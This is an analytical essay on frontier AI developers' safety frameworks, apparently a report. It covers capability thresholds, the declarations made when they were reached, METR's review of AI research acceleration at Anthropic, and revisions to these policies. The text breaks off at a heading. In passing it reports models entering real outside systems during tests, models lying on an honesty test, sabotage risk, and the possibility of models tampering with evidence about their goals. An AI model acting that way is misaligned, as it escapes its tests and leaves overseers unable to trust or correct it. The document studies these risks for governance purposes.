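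Nordmann was right to doubt the workshop's extrapolation about brain–computer interfaces, since by the end of 2020 no device let people transmit their thoughts at the speed of speech. His scepticism about AI proved much less accurate. His record suggests that neither confident extrapolation nor general scepticism is a reliable way to predict the future.

Developers have been fairly good at naming dangerous abilities, as Astra's cyberattack skills showed, but less good at predicting how well their tests would work. For example, Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative before slower studies could replace them.

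Capability thresholds also failed to prevent harm that arose in a less expected way. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during the companies' own tests. Several frameworks already listed cyberattacks, but a threshold for cyberattacks usually concerns what an attacker could do with a model, and no outside attacker was involved in these cases.

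Like the British pandemic plans, the frameworks were better at identifying a type of danger than at predicting how it would arrive. These few cases are a biased sample, because people remember striking successes and failures and forget the many warnings that came to nothing. Still, the cases give developers a reason to favour safeguards that would help in several scenarios, such as properly isolated test environments, over measures designed for one detailed scenario.

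Developers also have reason to keep revising their list of dangers. Mengesha and colleagues report that the US planning scenarios of the mid-2000s continued to shape emergency planning long after the threats had changed. They recommend that planners agree in advance on which signs should prompt a review of their scenarios. A developer could do the same for its thresholds, and count any serious incident that no threshold covered as one of those signs.

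## What have developers done when a threshold was reached?

Since May 2025, developers have announced several times that a model had reached a threshold, or that they could no longer be sure it hadn't. In the first cases, they switched on safeguards they had already prepared and then released the model. In a harder case in November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research before it had finished some of the protections its policy calls for.

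### The first declarations

| | Anthropic, 22 May 2025 | Google DeepMind, by June 2025 | OpenAI, 17 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatGPT agent |
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | An early-warning level below the company's first threshold for cyberattacks | "High" for biology: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats |
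| Evidence | Tests could not clearly rule the ability out, as they had for earlier models | Strong results on tests of hacking skills | No definitive evidence, but OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution |
| Who decided | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| What changed | Filters on dangerous requests and stronger security for the model's weights | More frequent testing and faster work on safeguards | Safeguards against biological misuse, including monitoring of requests |
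| What did not | The release went ahead the same day | The release went ahead | The release went ahead the same day |

Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not rule out that their models had the dangerous ability, and Google DeepMind acted because its model had come close enough to trigger a warning. None of the three concluded that its model definitely had the ability. OpenAI took the same approach to Astra in August 2026.

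If-then commitments are meant to have safeguards ready in time, so that no delay is necessary, and quick releases therefore don't necessarily show that thresholds change very little. In October 2024, Anthropic described its plans for the safeguards it activated in May 2025, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It planned real-time filters for requests and answers, slower monitoring to catch what the filters missed, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. This is fairly good evidence that the threshold made the company prepare.

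Anthropic also lowered the standard it had to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to it. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the policy or trying to meet a deadline.

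### A delay that no threshold required

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, a blogger's review of the model's documentation, explains that the model could have shown attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The public could not use a model of this class until June.

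Anthropic delayed general release after a dangerous ability appeared, as an if-then commitment would require, but it does not seem to have made such a commitment anywhere. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time had thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research. It applied its existing safeguards against known weapons and rated the sabotage risk as very low, though higher than for any earlier model.

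None of these thresholds concerned cyberattacks. GovAI notes that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations only as under "active assessment", and that Anthropic removed even that from version 3.0 in February 2026 without giving a reason. GovAI guessed that Anthropic no longer thought cyberattacks likely to cause a catastrophe, but within two months of the removal the company was holding back a model because of the risk of cyberattacks.

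Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California law, and the system card covered tests relating to that too. But Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says this framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, it didn't require the delay either.

By November, Anthropic was selling one underlying model under two names. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations with legitimate uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

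Anthropic was more careful than its policy required. Version 3.1 of the policy, from the same month as the delay, allows the company to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but releasing the model at once would not have broken any promise. The company responded to a danger that its thresholds had missed, so the case is better evidence for its leaders' judgement than for the thresholds.

### The run-up to the AI research threshold

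Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace its researchers, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

Anthropic became less confident with each new assessment that it was below this threshold, which it reworded twice during the year. Its February 2026 risk report found a very low risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, based partly on a staff survey. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed with the conclusion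 because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. A measure of overall capability was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date analysts chose as the start of the change. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers.

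In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

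In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

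### What METR found

METR reviewed the August report as part of a much closer study of the company, and published the review and the study on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

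Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear criteria for success. Progress on open-ended work may have been slower. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

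These figures are too uncertain to show whether a company is above or below a threshold of two. METR also relied on other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers accelerate. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

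Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His defence of the redactions is somewhat persuasive, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could spread the danger that the threshold concerns. Such an account would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to withhold it.

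### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It stressed that this was uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

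Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Twice that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

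Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so that it grows with the square root of each. Tripling that progress without extra computing power would take nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The two figures are close, but this doesn't confirm much, since METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's figure depends on a deliberately simple model.

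METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand a separate category, computing for experiments, as its researchers became more productive. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing for experiments to the power 0.45. Tripling progress therefore takes about 7.4 times the labour if computing for experiments stays the same, but only three times if it triples too. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

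This dispute matters more for regulation than for the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and a share somewhat under half could still be substantial. But if Tadepalli is right, a government could slow the acceleration considerably by limiting computing power for research.

### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Anthropic announced its decision in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Zinner compares three versions of a passage in these filings. The first, on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had happened in the past, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

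On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them.

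The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. In that model's system card, by contrast, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers. In September, METR (2026), which had tested an early version, also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it found the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers.

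Zinner points out that the filing and the system card can both be right, because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Mowshowitz (2026) was less satisfied. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discusses this part of the system card under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

A developer can act earlier if a threshold can be met by what it expects to happen, rather than only by results. Benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and Anthropic admitted that it had missed one before. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on.

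Anthropic disclosed the news in a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be frank there.

### What the policy then required

At this threshold, the policy calls for the security research, monitoring, checks on models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports described earlier. For the monitoring, Anthropic will record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including misconduct by employees or models. Anthropic's testers must also become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The policy itself sets no dates for finishing this work.

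Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should be able to stop its own employees, including the chief executive, from misusing the models. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that they have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

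Anthropic's promise to delay does not clearly apply to its declaration that the threshold had been met. Both scenarios in which the company must delay involve a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic based its declaration on expected models and a general trend, and it had said a day earlier that its newest released model did not qualify. One of the scenarios does cover a model that the company will "imminently" develop, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too.

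At first the declaration changed little that outsiders could see. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share. At that price, the 801 million shares the company itself was selling would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. News came on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy allowed the pause but does not clearly require it.

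The Future of Life Institute complained in its summer index that the frameworks have "weak teeth", which fits this case well. The institute also criticised missing audits and unclear authority over decisions, but Anthropic did better on those points. METR examined the company closely, and Anthropic's policy names the people who decide, though it does not specify what they must do once they have decided.

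### When developers and critics disagree about the rules

Developers have also been accused of not following their frameworks. Gallagher describes several cases recorded by the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The accounts come from a campaigner, but they include the companies' responses.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High for cyberattacks. Critics said that its framework then required safeguards against the model itself behaving badly, and that OpenAI had not shown it had them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. But it also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. The company had treated a similar uncertainty about biology as a reason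 to act.

In the same month, Google released a new version of its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so the Midas Project asked whether the company had published any. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It then added that it had run further tests and that they showed the system was safe to release. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, Google may have done the tests its framework required, but the public could not tell whether it had.

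In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but Gallagher thinks dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time.

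The xAI case was easy for outsiders to spot because the limit was a number. The OpenAI dispute was about what a sentence meant, and no independent body could settle it before the release. But numerical limits also have a weakness, since a model that scores 49% is hardly more honest than one that scores 51%.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short during its policy's first year. It had completed one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tests the policy specified. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and those in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic thought the risk from these lapses was minimal. The company deserves credit for publishing the list, though it was again the only judge of how much the lapses mattered.

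### Why judgement has replaced test scores

Easy tests stop being informative once harmless models can pass them. In an invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would pass the test 90% of the time. The table shows what testers learn as harmless models get better at the test.

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of the ability if the model passes | Chance of the ability if it fails |
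|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% | 5% |

In the first row, one result nearly settles the question and the other raises serious alarm. In the second, testers learn almost nothing from a pass. They can then build a harder test or look for other evidence and weigh it.

Anthropic has increasingly done the second. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under version 3.0 of its policy, and *Section 2* of the same online summary says that this version puts less weight on whether a test rules an ability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company began this shift in October 2024, when it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

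The system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, shows how much can depend on how a developer interprets a test result. Anthropic tested a variant of the model, trained to be helpful without refusing, on running influence campaigns. The variant scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and measured success against simulated people instead of real ones. These are good reasons to doubt the result, but they would apply equally to a score below the threshold range.

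Human experts have become more important in tests for novel weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's decision depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test it knew of dated from May. Studies with people are usually more realistic, but they are slow, and few outsiders can repeat them.

Some of the evidence on automated research is employees' opinions about how much AI helps them. In one early set of figures, heavy users of a model reported a median doubling of their productivity. LessWrong user wunan doubted these figures because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR's own assessment of Mythos 5.2 relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. In a METR report from late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving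 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A developer's judgement can be right even when its tests are poor. METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research because several other kinds of evidence supported it, including the absence of any public report of a model automating a key field. But self-interest can affect judgement more easily than test results, and Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold reached. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders would have found a biased judgement harder to detect than a false test score.

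### Precaution or a failed measurement?

Anthropic and OpenAI both activated safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had a dangerous ability. This is sensible when the possible harm is a biological attack and the safeguards already exist, because an attack could happen before a developer has proof. In the example above, a model that passes the easier test has an 11% chance of having the dangerous ability, which is enough to justify filtering requests about pathogens.

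Whether this rule applies depends on the quality of the tests as well as the model's ability. If the tests stay the same, the developer will not be able to rule out the ability in any later model either. The precaution may still be sound, but the threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and the developer cannot tell whether it needs stronger safeguards or has been using unnecessary ones.

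Developers have also acted inconsistently when unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of its doubts about biological weapons. In February 2026, it found automated research hard to rule out and responded by publishing a report on sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But in November, when it was unsure whether Mythos 5.2 met the newer automated-research threshold, it treated the model as not having met it. OpenAI could not robustly test whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods, and did not treat that as a reason to apply the disputed safeguards.

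One explanation is that the probabilities differed. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate research, and a remote possibility should not trigger the same response as a serious one. A less flattering explanation also fits the pattern. Developers may act on doubt when the response is ready and requires fairly little sacrifice, and ask for more evidence otherwise. The delay of Mythos Preview shows that Anthropic will sometimes make a large sacrifice, though the evidence of danger was unusually clear in that case.

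Developers could make this less arbitrary by stating in their frameworks, in advance, what probability would trigger each response. A developer might turn on filters when it thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has an ability, restrict access at 20% and stop development at 50%. The estimates would still depend on judgement, but the developer would have to publish them, and an outside reviewer with the same evidence could say whether they were too low.

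## Do revisions of the policies show learning or retreat?

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks too. Some revision is necessary, because the companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone had much experience testing for them. But a company can also use revisions to escape its promises, and it has little reason to admit doing so.

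### What counts as learning

In the 1970s, the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects its methods but keeps its aims, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 20 degrees. In double-loop learning, the organisation also questions its aims, which is like asking whether 20 degrees is the right temperature. STS scholars ask for something similar when they call for reflexivity.

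Replacing a test because models have memorised the answers is single-loop learning, since the developer changes its method but keeps its aim. In double-loop learning, the developer questions the aim itself, for example by asking whether one company should promise to keep its own risks low whatever its competitors do. Neither kind of learning is always an improvement, and a company that questions its aims may settle on more convenient ones.

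Argyris and Schön also contrasted an organisation's "espoused theory", the principles it says it follows, with its "theory-in-use", which people can infer from its behaviour. A revision can close the gap by changing either the behaviour or the stated principles.

Planned adaptation makes it easier to tell whether a revision is a genuine correction. The policy scholars Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term in 2010 for programmes that deliberately gather new knowledge and revise their rules in response. In the strict form of planned adaptation, an organisation sets the review date, the evidence and the reviewers before anyone knows which result would be convenient. US law, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often missed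 the deadline, but outsiders can sue when it does.

AI developers have adopted only parts of this approach. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures are good. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. The promise set a trigger for review but no reviewer, and the current policy no longer contains it.

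### Five tests for a revision

Without a planned review, outsiders have to judge a change from its timing, content and explanation. Five tests help.

1. Was the old rule about to bind? A company has more to gain from relaxing a rule that would soon force it to do something.
2. Did the reason come from evidence about risk, or from cost and rivalry? Both can be good reasons, but only evidence about risk shows that the old rule misjudged the danger.
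3. Did the change loosen the rule or tighten it?
4. Did the company publish its reasons in full?
5. Did anyone outside the company review the change before it took effect?

No single test shows whether a revision reflects learning or retreat. A company may discover that a rule is badly written only when it tries to follow it, so even an honest correction may come just before the rule would constrain the company. A revision looks most like retreat when it loosens a rule that is about to constrain the company, is justified by cost and has no outside review.

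### The record since 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024. The table shows how the revisions since then do on the first four tests.

| Revision | Main changes | Was the old rule about to bind? | Main reasons given | Direction | Reasons published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three; reasoned case instead of fixed tests; new threshold for AI research; wider escape clause | Yes for the testing interval, which Anthropic had just missed | Experience with testing | Mixed | Mostly, but the change log omits the escape clause |
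| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold; plans for deceptive models | No sign of it | New research | Mostly tightened | Yes |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Yes for that duty | The duty added complexity | Mixed | Briefly |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped; option to relax safeguards if a competitor lacks them | Partly: models were close to "High" in biology, but not in persuasion | Focus on severe harms; competition | Mixed | Yes |
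| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not withstand sophisticated insiders | Yes, within eight days | Evidence about the threat | Loosened | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; more on misalignment | No sign of it | New research | Tightened | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; regular risk reports added | Yes | Design flaws, competition and lack of regulation | Duties loosened, reporting tightened | At length |
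| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | Possibly | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Ruled out an easier reading | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | "Tracked capability levels" in some areas | No sign of it | More detailed tracking | Probably tightened | Briefly |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | No | None in the change log | Tightened | No |
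| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the novel weapons threshold | Unclear | Closer match to the threat | Unclear from the change log | One line |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see full risk reports; redactions must be disclosed | Yes: Anthropic declared the threshold met in November | Difficulty of defining the threshold; secrecy | Mixed | Yes |

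The fifth test doesn't need a column, because no developer appears to have published an independent review of a revision before adopting it. Outsiders have still had some influence, since Anthropic wrote version 3.1 after readers pointed out unclear passages in version 3.0. Its policy page offers a redline, a copy with every change marked, for each version from 2.2 to 3.3 except version 3.0. That was the revision readers most needed to check, though a redline might not have helped much because it was a complete rewrite.

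OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and its guidance for model behaviour. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same research, so their revisions must have depended partly on judgements about what counts as severe harm.

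Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* presented version 2.0 as the result of "a year of implementation and learning", and much of it fits that description. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them. The first version had also required a sixfold margin, measured in combined computing power and algorithmic efficiency, between the models Anthropic tested and the threshold. Anthropic dropped it because nobody could confidently predict the right margin. This was sensible single-loop learning, although the informal estimate that replaced the number is harder to check.

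Version 2.1 is more troubling because it dropped Anthropic's promise to define the next level of safety tests before developing a model at the current level. The change came on 31 March 2025, less than two months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that capabilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels. That may be true, but planning one step ahead was close to the purpose of the policy.

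Four of Anthropic's changes relaxed a requirement that was about to take effect or had just taken effect. They concerned the testing interval, the definition of the next level, protection against insiders and, in version 3.0, the promise to pause. If each correction were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, the chance of all four loosening it would be one in sixteen. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because people who work under a rule quickly notice if it is too strict and gets in their way, but may not notice if it is too lax. Even a completely sincere company would therefore tend to loosen the rules it was about to face.

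This makes outside review more important, since outsiders are more likely to look for rules that are missing or too weak. Cyberattacks are a good example of such a gap. Anthropic removed its policy's reference to them in February 2026, and by April it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of the risk of cyberattacks. It revised the policy in late April, May and July without adding a threshold for them, even though events had provided unusually clear evidence for a tighter rule.

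### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a case to the US government for regulation.

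Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards as a commitment but moved several stronger measures, including security against theft by most governments, to the recommendations.

GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with a high standard for future models, which it could lower if competitors were less careful. It now starts with a lower standard and promises to go further mainly when competitors do or when it has a clear lead. The two arrangements could lead to the same result, but under the old one Anthropic had to justify doing less.

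In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and maintaining its roadmap of safety goals. The reports cover publicly available models, as well as models used only inside the company if they pose significant additional risks. Including internal models was a substantial gain, since a developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and acknowledge when it considers the risks significant, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

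### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he started pushing for the change in February 2025 and takes significant responsibility for it. He argues that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws.

He says the original policies were mainly meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. Getting one company to pause alone was never a central goal. Most of the pressure was supposed to come from embarrassment, because a company would not want to fall short of a standard it had publicly named.

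Karnofsky thinks this worked well for jailbreaks. To make its models resistant, Anthropic had to build filters into its products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and persuade companies that resold its models to use the filters too. Each task involved busy people with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

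The results for security were mixed. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less glamorous improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought the weights had to be safe even from sophisticated employees with authorised access, a standard Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

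Karnofsky thinks the policy was doing harm when it came to more capable models. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the next thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of models reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement never applied. There was also "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the thresholds.

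He concludes that companies should set ambitious but achievable goals. He writes that a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Version 3.0 therefore splits the old policy into three parts: recommendations on what would make AI safe, risk reports on how safe it is now, and a roadmap of goals that Anthropic expects it can meet.

It is too early to know whether the roadmap puts as much pressure on the company as the old threat of a pause did. Karnofsky calls this an open question. By April, five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones, but success with goals that a company can reach in five weeks is little evidence of how it will handle difficult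 ones.

Karnofsky also rejects the idea that a pause would have alerted the world to the danger. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and he expects a similar period of doubt at each new threshold. He thinks a company that paused during such a period would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He accepts that a unilateral pause could sometimes be right, but he doesn't think anyone can reliably specify when in advance.

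Karnofsky's argument is the most serious challenge to if-then commitments because he helped invent them. If he is right, developers can usefully promise to build safeguards they know how to build, but should be wary of promising to stop when they don't know how to build them. He has good evidence for the first claim, since Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards. His evidence for the second comes mostly from his own impressions of one company that never had to carry out its promise to stop.

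### Why the explanations don't quite match

Karnofsky's account differs from Anthropic's other explanations. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to the collective-action problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. In its announcement, Anthropic cited a combination of ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone.

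But Karnofsky writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity, so reassuring them that everyone else would cooperate wouldn't help. He also denies that the recent failure of regulation, which he considers old news, prompted the change.

Both explanations could be true, since a badly designed rule can also put a company at a disadvantage. Which one mattered more affects whether the pause commitment might return. If competition was the main reason, Anthropic should restore it once a law binds its competitors. If the main reason was that nobody can write a good commitment to pause, a law would make no difference. Anthropic published unusually full reasons for version 3.0, but an outsider still can't tell what would lead it to restore the commitment.

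The old rule was also close to taking effect. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. For a model with that ability, version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which did part of what an affirmative case would have done, but the company no longer had to show that the risks were acceptable.

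Karnofsky did not want to wait because he thought a change at the "last possible moment" would send a worse signal to other developers, and that this moment might come fairly soon. The long preparation counts against the idea that Anthropic panicked. It also means that for a year, someone whose main job was the policy argued for removing its best-known promise while the company continued to publish it. Under planned adaptation, Anthropic would have announced that the promise was under review.

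### GovAI's verdict and the critics'

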